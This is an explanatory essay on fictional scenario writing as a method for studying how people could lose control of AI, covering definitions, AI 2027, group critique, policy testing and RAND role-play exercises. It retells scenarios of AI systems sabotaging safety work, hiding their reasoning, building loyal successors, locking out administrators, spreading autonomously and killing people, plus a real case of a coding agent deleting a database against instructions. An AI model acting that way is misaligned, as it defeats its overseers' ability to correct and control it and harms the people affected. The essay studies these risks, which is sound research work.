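# Fictional scenario writing as a method for identifying loss of human control over AI

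## What scenario writing is and what loss of control means

Fictional scenario writing is a way of studying a possible future danger by writing a concrete, step-by-step account of how it could come about. Each scenario describes one possible course of events among many. Military analysts used the method to think about nuclear war, and planners at an oil company used it to think about their market. More recently, researchers, forecasters and policy analysts have used it to work out how people could lose control of artificial intelligence. Loss of control here means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult.

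Writing a scenario can lead its author to consider developments that a general prediction leaves out. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and later a governance researcher at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the near future of AI. It is easy to predict that many people will talk to chatbots, but Kokotajlo had to write down what happened after that. He therefore considered that users would ask the chatbots about their feelings and opinions, and that somebody at each company would have to decide what the chatbots answered. He guessed that companies would train them to repeat a dull party line, and that customers would then demand more personality. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), that he would not have thought about any of this without going through the years one at a time.

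### What counts as losing control

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February of that year, instead defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

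"No clear path" describes what people can see at the time, while the newer phrase describes what they would have to give up to regain control. The difference matters when the way to stop a runaway system is obvious but terrible, such as cutting the power to half a continent. The 2025 wording arguably excludes this case because the path is clear, while the 2026 wording includes it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the newer definition and plans for such cases. His most drastic response to an AI system that works against human control is to shut down power and production infrastructure and accept catastrophic collateral damage. The older phrase still appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda by AI scientists from several countries.

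Stix and colleagues wanted terms that officials could act on. They place events on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and they divide the result into three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can do it, perhaps at great cost.
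- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. Stix and colleagues warn that their boundaries are not exact. They also use the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so the scheme does not measure the two separately. The strict degree ties permanence to the worst possible harm, but Gruetzemacher points out that people might never regain control and still survive, in a world much worse than it could have been. Such a world fits "impossible" in the 2026 definition but has no obvious place among the three degrees.

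Three cases show where the definitions differ. In the first, reported by Stix and colleagues, a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. This would not be loss of control under either edition of the international report, because people regained control easily. It might be under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which defines the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", since nobody had reliably directed this one. Stix and colleagues think that reading is too literal, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant impact on the European market. They class the deletion as a deviation, which, somewhat confusingly, they do not consider loss of control.

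Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) would give a different answer. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, they object that most writing on the subject never explains what control is, and they propose defining it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In this wider sense, the database owner did lose control of one thing, at a low level, but kept control of nearly everything else. The definition is useful because it makes people state who has lost control of what. But it also covers many ordinary mishaps, so it would be little help to an official who wants to know when to declare an emergency.

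An outbreak that does great damage and then ends is harder to classify. Stix and colleagues take their example from *CyberChain Reaction*, a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks human administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the systems offline, but the AI is hard to remove and recovery is slow. The 2025 wording left open whether a recoverable disaster qualified, and Stix and colleagues classified this one as bounded loss of control. Under the 2026 wording, a scenario in which people regain control still counts as loss of control if regaining it is "extremely costly", although the wording gives no figure for that. How the scenario ends also affects what a government can learn from it. Gruetzemacher argues that where recovery is possible, governments need a plan to contain the system and then remove the threat before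 they lift the containment. Such a plan can't help if recovery is impossible, so the work has to be done beforehand.

The definitions differ most on whether a slow transfer of decisions to AI counts as loss of control. Companies and ministries might hand one task after another to AI systems because the systems are faster and cheaper. No system resists anybody, but some years later the people who knew how to do the work have left, and nobody proposes taking it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "passive" loss of control and sets it aside in a footnote to concentrate on systems that actively undermine control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes it. Gruetzemacher classifies it as accidental loss of control, while Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because they find it too uncertain for their method. Chin and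 colleagues' definition covers it most easily, because on their account people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

Whether control has been lost depends largely on why nobody reverses the transfer. If a ministry could take its decisions back next month at modest expense, it has control and is not using it. If taking them back means rebuilding a profession that no longer exists while patients depend on the system every day, then regaining control is extremely costly, and the 2026 definition fits even though the system always followed instructions. Control is lost somewhere between these two situations, but it would be hard to name the day, which is why Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem". Someone who writes out the process year by year has to choose a date, even if it is only the year when the last person able to do the job by hand retires.

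### Forecasts, fiction, threat models and exercises

A forecast states how likely something is or when it will happen, and can be a single number. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) explains why the oil company's planners turned to scenarios instead of looking for better forecasting techniques. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so they do well until the world changes in a major way, and then they are wrong when the company most needs them to be right.

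Writing about AI has blurred the line between scenarios and forecasts. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025, is a scenario forecast, meaning a dated scenario presented as its writers' best guess. Kokotajlo concedes in Sun's interview that events are extremely unlikely to happen exactly as written, but he expects the scenario to broadly resemble what happens. "Best guess" means only that the writers could think of no likelier course in the same detail, so the scenario can still be very improbable.

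Kokotajlo distinguishes scenario writing from most fiction by its aim. He says most fiction is meant to entertain or to prove a point, and he considers it dangerous to learn from because its writers are not trying to represent reality. *AI 2027* was an attempt to predict. However, the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it several times to make it more entertaining, which may weaken the distinction. Kokotajlo responds that the events remained the team's best guess and that the rewriting was meant to make them engaging. If so, the distinction still holds for the content. An outsider would find this hard to verify because Alexander was rewriting during the same months that the team was incorporating comments from more than a hundred readers. Someone with all the drafts could compare them event by event.

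How much a writer's aim matters depends on how the reader uses the scenario. A reader who treats it as evidence of what its writers expect needs to know that they were sincere and didn't replace a likely event with a more exciting one. Sincerity hardly matters if the reader only wants to know whether a particular attack could work. For example, whether a trick for stealing a password works doesn't depend on why a thriller writer described it.

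A threat model is an explicit account of how a harm could come about, including its causes, the conditions it depends on and the points where somebody could prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* outlines one by naming three factors behind loss of control: AI systems capable of undermining control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. A scenario describes one way the events in a threat model could unfold, and adds dates and people.

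*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) shows how analysts can search for failures without writing a story. They treat an organisation as a loop in which a controller acts on a process and receives feedback from it, and they ask four questions about where the loop could break. Suppose an engineer's job is to halt an AI agent if it misbehaves. She could see an accurate warning and let the agent run anyway. Her monitor could give her a false or late reading. She could press the stop button and the command might never reach the agent, or the agent could receive it and keep running. An analyst with this list has to consider all four failures, while a scenario writer will usually pick one and follow it. But the writer can also explore what happens after the failure, including who notices, who covers it up, and what a rival company does the following week.

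In a tabletop exercise, participants in a guided role-play decide how their assigned actors respond to a developing situation, so events can go where no single author intended. Kokotajlo's team played such games while drafting *AI 2027*. In one of them, someone proposed that the advanced AI systems build a reliable lie detector for humans. This made a previously impossible treaty possible, because rival governments could question each other's leaders every day about whether they were complying. The president also used the device to test people's loyalty. Several of them failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. Kokotajlo says the team had not been thinking about lie detectors until then.

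### From RAND to AI safety

Herman Kahn developed scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, and the name came from Leo Rosten, one of the film people he spent time with, according to strategy+business. Kahn studied nuclear war, which had almost no history to learn from. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* records his view that scenarios can serve as artificial "case histories" that partly make up for the lack of real ones. He also thought that a story helped people grasp many interacting factors at once, including political personalities, and could raise questions that might get lost in the complications of real events. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, sought him out. Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023), in *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, date Shell's long-term planning to 1965 and trace its method to Kahn. The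 method is well known in business largely because of that crisis, though foreseeing one crisis doesn't show how often such planners are right. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) proposes that Shell also used its scenarios strategically, to answer arguments about oil from OPEC and the Club of Rome.

Kokotajlo came to the method through AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast the future of AI. It held an online workshop, on a date he is unsure of, where participants wrote vignettes, or short scenarios, against a timer. Some wrote dated timelines, and others described a day in the life of a character in 2035 with an AI husband. *What 2026 Looks Like* grew out of the workshop.

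Scenario writing appealed for much the same reason as it had to Kahn. Air-crash investigators can compare a new accident with hundreds of old ones, but nobody can do that for lost control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described loss-of-control scenarios as hypothesised, drew most of its evidence from laboratory tests in which models showed rudimentary forms of the relevant behaviour, and listed the lack of detailed threat modelling among the field's gaps. Invented cases are a poor substitute in one respect, because investigators of a real crash sometimes find a part that broke in a way no engineer had imagined. An invented accident contains only what its author put there and what follows from it, though the chatbots show that what follows can still surprise the author.

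### Four claims a scenario can support

People draw four different conclusions from scenarios, often drawing more than one from the same scenario without noticing the change. The most modest is that a route to loss of control is possible. For this the scenario has to be plausible, meaning that it is consistent with what is known and has no step that informed critics can rule out. The evidence is technical and concerns each step separately. In February 2026, for instance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. This made a story set that month less plausible if its AI rented its own servers. The objection is weaker for the same story set some years later, so critics have to repeat the check as models improve. An impossible step rules out only the route that depends on it.

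A scenario may also reveal an overlooked hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm if other things also go wrong, even when the rest of the plot is far-fetched. While working at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote an unpublished scenario and realised from it that companies trailing a few months behind the leader would suddenly have an interest in calling for safety rules. That observation about incentives does not depend on the rest of the scenario coming true. To show that a hazard had been overlooked, someone has to check what experts had already listed and then confirm from evidence outside the story that the condition exists. It would also help to know whether someone using a checklist like the one for the engineer and her stop button would have found it faster.

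However carefully plotted, a scenario cannot establish that real institutions lack a safeguard. In *CyberChain Reaction*, the administrators are locked out. Engineers at a particular hospital can test in an afternoon whether they could disconnect its machines without using the accounts an intruder had seized. They would also need some reason to think that disconnecting the machines would have changed the outcome, since a missing safeguard does not always make a difference.

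Scenarios are least useful for estimating how likely loss of control is. Such an estimate needs rates from comparable events, forecasters with a record that others can check, or a model whose assumptions are open to inspection, and even a careful scenario provides none of these. The experts whose views the international report collects range from those who find loss of control implausible to those who find it likely enough to deserve attention. Stix and colleagues reviewed a large literature of scenarios to arrive at their three degrees, but did not estimate how likely any of them was.

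## Writing, criticising and revising a scenario in a group

Someone who writes a scenario alone tends to leave in assumptions they never thought to question. Groups that write about the future of AI therefore usually work in rounds, in which one person writes a draft, others point out what could not happen, and the writer revises it. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) uses the simplest version of this procedure.

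### The Vignettes Project

Participants draft vignettes and ask for comments on the vignettes' realism. They revise the drafts and ask again until criticism of the realism subsides.

AI Impacts had five purposes. It wanted to check whether people could write plausible concrete stories based on their abstract views about AI, especially theories of how AI might cause human extinction and proposals for how things could go safely. It hoped that thinking through concrete cases would improve participants' intuitions, and that themes worth studying would recur across the stories. It also wanted to show more of the range of plausible futures, to make people's thinking less biased, and to keep a collection that others could use.

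The check on abstract views is the most useful of these for studying loss of control, because a view can fail it. For example, someone who believes an AI system could quietly take over a country's institutions has to write down how the finance ministry loses the ability to overrule it, and may find that they can't explain how this would happen.

Reducing bias is harder, since AI Impacts acknowledges that it had no systematic way to choose which scenarios to write. Volunteers write the futures they already have in mind, so even a hundred vignettes could all miss the same possibility. CFG, a European think tank, first constructed its AI scenarios systematically, then drew on its staff's judgement and feedback sessions with independent experts. A systematic approach can produce futures that no volunteer would have picked, but only by varying factors that somebody has already thought of.

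The project's main workshop took place online on 25 and 26 June 2021, after a smaller trial some months earlier. Kokotajlo organised it with Katja Grace of AI Impacts. According to the announcement (AI Impacts, 2021), people could come on Friday if the workshop counted as work for them and on Saturday if it counted as play. They didn't need literary talent or realistic views about the future, because the aim was to write down whatever view they had and improve it. Anyone who didn't want to write could come just to criticise.

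The organisers gave two examples of the criticism they wanted. A critic might ask whether the US government would really do nothing at that point in the story, if the writer has overlooked how an obvious actor would respond. Or the story might have twenty nations promising each other not to build a certain kind of AI, and the critic would ask why and how they made that promise, since the writer has described a result without the process behind it. Both mistakes are easy to make when writing alone, because a writer who is concentrating on getting one character to the ending forgets about the others.

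One reader replied to the announcement with a vignette in which AI makes it easy to produce virulent ideologies. Ideologues crowd out researchers, small civil wars break out between neighbours, and chip production declines. The technology for generating ideologies is lost, and many stagnant years pass before people return to scientific thought. A critic could ask why no army kept such a powerful weapon. The writer would then have to explain the loss or let somebody keep the technology, which would change the whole second half of the story.

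*What 2026 Looks Like* appeared about six weeks after the workshop. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo guesses that he wrote the first version there in a couple of hours and then worked on it half-time for about two months, so most of the work came after the workshop. Other drafts went into a public collection, where AI Impacts kept them open to comment and invited criticism of anything unrealistic. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) also rates the stories, but each rating combines realism with ease of reading and how well the story evokes a useful intuition, so a high rating doesn't mean that a story withstood much criticism.

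### What it means when the critics fall silent

Stopping when criticism subsides makes sense if the aim is only a plausible scenario, though critics also stop objecting for reasons unrelated to realism. They get tired, or feel rude objecting a third time. The writer may have replaced every disputed detail with something vaguer, which leaves less to object to and less to learn. Or the critics may share the writer's assumptions, in which case further rounds with the same people won't help.

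Participants in the 2021 AI Impacts workshop may have shared assumptions, because it was held on LessWrong, an online forum whose members had been discussing AI catastrophe for years. Such people are good at noticing when the AI in a story has no motive for what it does, but they may be less likely than a trade unionist to notice that nobody goes on strike when millions of people lose their jobs. A group can test its agreement by showing the finished draft to outsiders who expect a different future. If the outsiders raise new objections, the group had stopped objecting partly because of who its members were.

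Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland used a different test in a writing session they ran to prepare for *AI 2027*. Romeo Dean, one of the co-authors, took part and later reprinted the instructions in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025). Each writer had to be able to win an argument with an imaginary critic who complains that the story makes too many unjustified assumptions. The writer wins by asking for a change, other than removing content, that would make the story more plausible, if the critic can't think of one.

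Testing a scenario against an imaginary critic prevents writers from avoiding criticism by being vague. It also sets a higher standard than plausibility, because a writer can finish a plausible story while thinking that several others are more likely. Its weakness is that the imaginary critic knows only what the writer knows.

### Comparing scenarios on a wall

The writers in that session had two hours. They divided the future into five stages, starting in the present. The stages ended either with superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at most important cognitive tasks) or with an explanation of why nobody would build it by 2074. The organisers asked for events relevant to when superintelligence would arrive, whether humanity would involuntarily lose control of the future within five years of its arrival, and whether the outcome would be good. They also suggested topics, including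 the automation of AI research and how governments would behave.

Such instructions keep people from spending their two hours on self-driving cars, but they also make it harder to learn from recurring themes. If twenty writers all describe the automation of AI research, it may be because the organisers told them to cover it. Dean advises new writers to think "probably" only about the United States and China, so writers who follow this advice will not explore what other countries, such as India, might do.

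Kokotajlo describes other sessions in which people wrote for three hours, then read one another's work for an hour. The organisers printed the scenarios and taped them along a wall, from the fastest futures to the slowest, so that people could walk past them as in an art gallery. Two writers could then look for the point where their stories diverged. The stories might agree about the next three years, after which one had an intelligence explosion, with AI rapidly improving AI, and the other had AI gradually transforming the economy. Because both stories had dates, the writers could also find out later who had been right. Kokotajlo says he can't post the stories because the sessions were held under the Chatham House rule, which protects speakers' identities.

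Two writers may disagree long before their stories diverge. Suppose both stories have AI doing most programming by 2028, but one writer thinks a shortage of programmers was holding research back and the other thinks it was a shortage of chips. Their stories could still match until 2029. The writers would discover the disagreement sooner if they asked each other why the shared events happen, as well as when.

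A group can sensibly begin by ordering the stories by speed, since speed may affect whether people keep control. Dean's scenario splits in 2032 into a fast branch, in which the United States wins the race and then loses control of its AI, and a slow branch, in which China wins and keeps control. In his view, a slower course favours China and also gives people more time to work out how to control the systems. He says he did not choose these outcomes because he thinks China is better at preventing a takeover. But two equally fast stories can end differently, and a wall arranged by speed would put them side by side.

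### How the AI Futures Project made *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on *AI 2027* by themselves for a couple of months before Thomas Larsen, Jonas Vollmer and Dean joined them. Scott Alexander joined towards the end. They all belonged to or worked with the AI Futures Project, a new forecasting non-profit. According to *AI 2027*, they wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then discarded this draft and repeated the process.

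Writing a scenario in chronological order makes it harder to contrive the outcome, because each month's events have to start from what happened the month before. A writer who begins with a catastrophe can always invent a blunder to cause it. Starting the scenario again also has an advantage, because the writers can re-examine its early stages knowing where the story went.

The team made some corrections in response to the news. Kokotajlo recalls that an early draft had SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, becoming law. It didn't, and the published version assumes no meaningful regulation. The team avoided predicting the 2024 presidential election by publishing after it. For the 2028 election, they asked policy specialists and congressional staffers who would win. Nobody knew, and the team had Vice President Vance win. Kokotajlo asks readers not to read much into that choice.

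When the writers reached the strangest months of 2027, they paused to play tabletop exercises. They considered turning one game into the scenario, but used the games only for inspiration. They put the number of exercises at about 25, though AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives more than a dozen in one place and over 30 in another. At least a hundred readers commented on the draft, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technology. Alexander rewrote the text, and the team credits him with the fun parts and itself with the boring ones.

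The team wrote the scenario's two endings in different ways. They wrote the "race" ending, in which humanity loses control, by asking at each step what seemed most plausible, so it is their best guess at what would happen. For the "slowdown" ending, they returned to the point where the two endings branch, decided in advance that humans would stay in control, and asked what would be most likely to lead there. The result is the most believable way they could find to avoid the loss of control.

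In the race ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models, and fear of falling behind becomes an argument against every proposal to slow down. By September 2027 a model called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, thinks in a form that people can't read, and has different goals from those OpenBrain tried to give it. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, but the evidence is circumstantial and the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. A committee of company managers and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the government's trust through office politics and good advice, and gradually takes over the company, much of the economy and the weapons programmes. It makes a deal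 with China's leading AI, and the two governments replace both systems with a joint one that they believe is loyal to them. In 2030 the joint system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, humans lose control long before they are killed. It describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The economy was booming that month, politics was friendlier, and nothing would have looked like an emergency to an official.

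The writers themselves identify one load-bearing assumption, a claim whose failure would change the outcome. People can't read Agent-4's thoughts because OpenBrain has let its models pass themselves long lists of numbers instead of written words. The writers say that if the models still did most of their thinking in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic. They deny that superhuman persuasion is load-bearing, because they think the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. But typical lobbyists don't persuade governments to hand over their weapons programmes, so this claim holds only if the government in the story agrees mainly out of fear of China.

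### Objections after a hundred reviews

A few weeks after publication, the AI Futures Project collected some objections from new critics. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, questioned the branch in which OpenBrain catches Agent-4 and locks the memory bank that its copies share. Dai asked why Agent-4 did nothing, even though it runs the company's cybersecurity and so could read the messages about its own exposure.

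Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said he had considered it before publication but decided not to change the story. He replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might make its decision out of Agent-4's sight. He also said that trying to escape earlier would have been very risky. He added that readers could take the point as an objection to the slowdown ending, since AI does succeed at politics in the other ending.

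These answers may be good enough to keep the step plausible. Still, the team had stopped revising with at least one known objection unresolved. In this kind of group, the writers decide which comments to act on, however many reviewers there are.

Other critics challenged the assumptions behind the plot. Max Harms doubted that one American company would be clearly ahead, that the Trump administration would have a basically sane and predictable AI policy, and that companies would keep their best models to themselves. The reviewers of *AI 2027* included Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about the current approach to AI, so they were more mixed than a like-minded group that might have let these assumptions pass. Without a record of who objected to what, an outsider can't tell whether the team never heard these doubts or heard them and disagreed.

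### What the writers say they learned

Kokotajlo gives two main examples of ideas that came out of this work. One is that lagging companies would gain a reason to call for regulation. He first made this observation in his unpublished scenario at OpenAI, and it also appears in *AI 2027*. In July 2027 of that scenario, OpenBrain's American competitors demand immediate rules to slow it down, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. The other is the AI-built lie detector, which came up in one of the games.

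Both examples are Kokotajlo's own recollections, from an interview in which he was also encouraging listeners to try the method. Nobody has compared his team with a similar one that spent the same hours on ordinary analysis, which might also have shown that a company in second place would like the leader to slow down. The lie detector is the more persuasive example because it is hard to think of a checklist that would have included it, but one good surprise in about 25 games is little evidence of how often such surprises occur.

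Dean, who wrote his 2032 scenario over three Sundays, left a better record by publishing it with the parts he no longer believed and notes on what had changed. Writing the story gave him dates to check. In it, China learns to make advanced chip-printing machines at about the pace he then considered most likely. After talking to some experts, he thought progress would probably be slower and put the story's pace at about his 30th percentile. He also changed his mind about where companies would get the data to train robots.

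Dean also left in some of Kokotajlo's criticism. In the fast branch, AI systems trained to love humans keep them around like old toys, get bored and leave to explore space, then return about a century later with different values and destroy the solar system. Kokotajlo wrote that he wasn't really convinced and asked why the systems would get bored. He suggested that their values could drift through their experiences and the ideas that spread among them, much as people's do, and that they might notice too late and not tell anyone. Dean printed this as a footnote and kept his own version, so readers can compare the two.

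### The contest for alternative scenarios

The team wanted people who disagreed with *AI 2027* to write something better. They offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, $100 for finding an error, and at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast. Kokotajlo says about 15 people entered the scenario contest, mostly with work of very low quality. In one entry, everything stayed normal until a superintelligence hacked its way out of a data centre and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved on to global governance. Other entries skipped large parts of the timeline or left important questions unanswered.

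The judges partly measured plausibility by their own expectations, so an entry could lose points for disagreeing with them. But skipping several years is a fault whatever a judge expects. Kokotajlo thinks the people best placed to write scenarios are too busy at AI companies to do it. He would particularly like to hear from optimists, who seldom explain in detail how companies will make AI safe or who will control it.

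An alternative scenario by a reader called Yitzi, which the AI Futures Project discussed separately, exposed a limitation of the best-guess rule. In *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The team agreed that this could happen. They explained that if each shock had, say, a 30% chance, they would leave each one out of their scenario because it was less likely than not, although at least one would probably occur. If the three shocks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will therefore describe a world with unusually few interruptions. The imaginary critic doesn't help, because adding any particular shock makes the story less likely.

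### Testing a policy by writing the story in which it works

AI Futures Project later applied scenario writing to policy. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests that anyone with a proposal should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If nobody can write one in which the proposal deals with the hard problems, that is a serious warning, though a proposal that passes this test might still be bad. The paper compares this to asking a builder for blueprints before awarding a contract, since bids without blueprints are easy to reject, even though having them doesn't make a builder the right choice.

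Asking what happens next exposes gaps in many proposals. One common strategy is for the United States to beat China to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. If it succeeds and has a year's lead, the scenario's writers have to decide what the American president does during that year, such as sabotaging Chinese laboratories or offering China a deal. The strategy of winning the race leaves that open. Retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI has a similar gap if AI soon learns the jobs they are retraining for.

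To find weak steps, the team asks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing. A story about a treaty fails this test if each country could gain by cheating and, for no stated reason, none tries. One reader objected that the test is no use with leaders who act on ego or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The team does allow for actors who misjudge their interests or fail to coordinate, if the writer makes the reason explicit. For example, a president can wreck a treaty out of vanity if the story has already established that he is vain.

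The clearest example of the method changing a plan comes from the team's own work. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing this, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder if neither country could verify that the other was complying, and that much of the technology to check this didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme, earlier in the story, to develop it. They say that this also changed what they wanted governments to do now. A memo with "verifiable pause" as a bullet point could have hidden the problem, because its writers wouldn't have had to work out when the technology would be ready.

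The problems a policy must address depend on the scenario. The team tests legal liability for AI companies at the point in *AI 2027* when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain may lose control if it continues or lose the race if it stops, and the prospect of a lawsuit does little about either danger. But the team accepts that liability could do more in a future where the main danger is criminals misusing AI, because courts could still make the company pay. Liability could also be a useful part of a larger package. A critic can make a policy fail by choosing an unsuitable scenario, just as a supporter can make it work by twisting the story.

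The team acknowledges four costs:

- A story doesn't show which details its writers are confident about or which ones matter, so readers can get stuck arguing over trivia.
- It takes longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for a busy official.
- Writers can become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over.
- They can become attached to one future and choose policies that work only in that one.

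They recommend footnotes, a short summary for officials, outside reviewers and several scenarios with different starting points.

AI Futures Project's policy scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the team presents as a recommendation. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the plan relies on about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI being in large data centres that governments can declare, and that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. It also reports the writers' estimate that this plan or something like it has a 5–20% chance of happening. They may be right that the plan would work if governments adopted it, but their own question about equilibrium also applies to whether governments would adopt it. In a discussion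 opened by Tremlett (2026), also titled *AI 2040*, one reader wondered whom such scenarios were for, given how little politicians know or care about these things.

### A worked example

The following vignette is invented, as are its critics. It concerns an electricity company that delegates more and more decisions to AI, and the first draft has six sentences:

> In 2029 a regional electricity company that can't find enough control-room staff installs an AI system to recommend which power stations to run. The recommendations are good, and in 2030 the company lets the system carry out routine decisions by itself. By 2033 the system makes nearly every decision, and the company has cut its operators from forty to six. During a cold spell in January 2034 the system cuts off a whole town to protect a transformer. The operators try to take over, but the system does not let them, and the company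 never regains control of its grid.

An engineer objects to the refusal. Nothing earlier in the story gives the system a reason to resist, and people could disconnect it and work the switches by hand. A former regulator asks why her old agency did nothing while the company got rid of 34 operators. A manager at a neighbouring company objects to "never", because his company would lend some staff and the utility could train more within a few years. The writer accepts all three points:

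> From 2029 a regional electricity company hands more and more decisions about its grid to an AI system, but it keeps forty operators because the regulator requires it. Meanwhile, its customers install several hundred thousand batteries and car chargers, which the system adjusts every few seconds. By 2033 the operators mostly watch screens, and few of them have ever run the grid by hand. In January 2034 the system wrongly cuts off a town. The operators switch it off, as they are entitled to do, and it stops at once. Without it they can safely supply only two-thirds of the demand, and after two days of rolling blackouts in freezing weather the government orders the company to switch it back on. Training the operators and replacing equipment takes three years, during which the company depends on a system it no longer trusts.

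In the revised scenario, the AI obeys every instruction instead of rebelling. The company can still regain control, but only through three years of work or through blackouts that the government won't tolerate. This arguably meets the 2026 definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is "extremely costly". The outcome now depends on the operators' lack of practice, which hardly mattered in the first draft because the system would have defeated experts too.

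All three critics might now be satisfied, and under AI Impacts' rule the vignette would be finished. But they all come from the electricity business, and someone who makes household batteries could point out that a battery can return to a simple fixed setting when it stops receiving instructions. If most batteries did that safely, the operators might be able to supply nearly everyone, and the crisis could be over by evening.

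To find the assumptions that the ending depends on, the group changes one detail at a time and checks whether the ending still follows. The cold spell could be a heatwave and the town could be a factory, but the assumptions in the table are harder to replace.

| Load-bearing assumption | Warning sign | Safeguard missing in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can't meet normal demand without the AI | They supply less of the demand in each successive drill | Regular drills without the AI, with a minimum result |
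| Batteries and chargers depend on its instructions | The company connects new devices without testing what they do when instructions stop | A safe default setting on every device |
| The regulator counts operators but doesn't test their skills | Staff numbers hold steady while hours of manual practice fall | A licence that requires recent practice |
| Recovery takes years | Experienced operators retire and training courses close | A reserve of trained operators shared between companies |
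| The government can't tolerate long blackouts | Hospitals and care homes give up their own generators | Backup power for people who can't safely go without |

The last column describes only the invented company, so an analyst would have to find out which of these safeguards a real utility already has. The top row would be a good place to start, because the utility could put its operators in a training simulator, switch off the AI and measure how much of a winter evening's demand they can meet.

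## Role-play exercises in which players decide what happens next

In the electricity vignette, the writer decided how the operators, the regulator and the government behaved, and the critics could only object afterwards. In a role-play exercise, a different player takes each of these parts. Whoever plays the regulator looks after the regulator's interests and doesn't know what the company is planning.

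A facilitator usually stands in for the rest of the world, introducing news through injects and determining what the players' actions achieve. If one team tries to steal another's AI model, the facilitator may apply a rule, roll dice or use their own judgment to settle the outcome. Organisers who want to study loss of control can either announce in an inject that AI has escaped control or leave it to the players whether that happens.

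### A cyberattack in two turns

RAND, the institute where Kahn developed scenarios, runs the Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence) exercises. In each, 10 to 16 people usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Girven, who describes the series for RAND, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 hours of players' time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025.

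The exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with busy people from different backgrounds. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that politics and the weak points in infrastructure are much the same as now. Someone playing the treasury secretary, for example, represents the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held the job. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting.

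In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a huge cyberattack against driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. Participants question the expert and then discuss what to tell the president, including whether to use force against a suspected state and whether to shut down digital systems.

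The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have established that AI agents carried out the attack by themselves and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The committee has to advise the president again, and the facilitator asks participants what they now think of their earlier advice.

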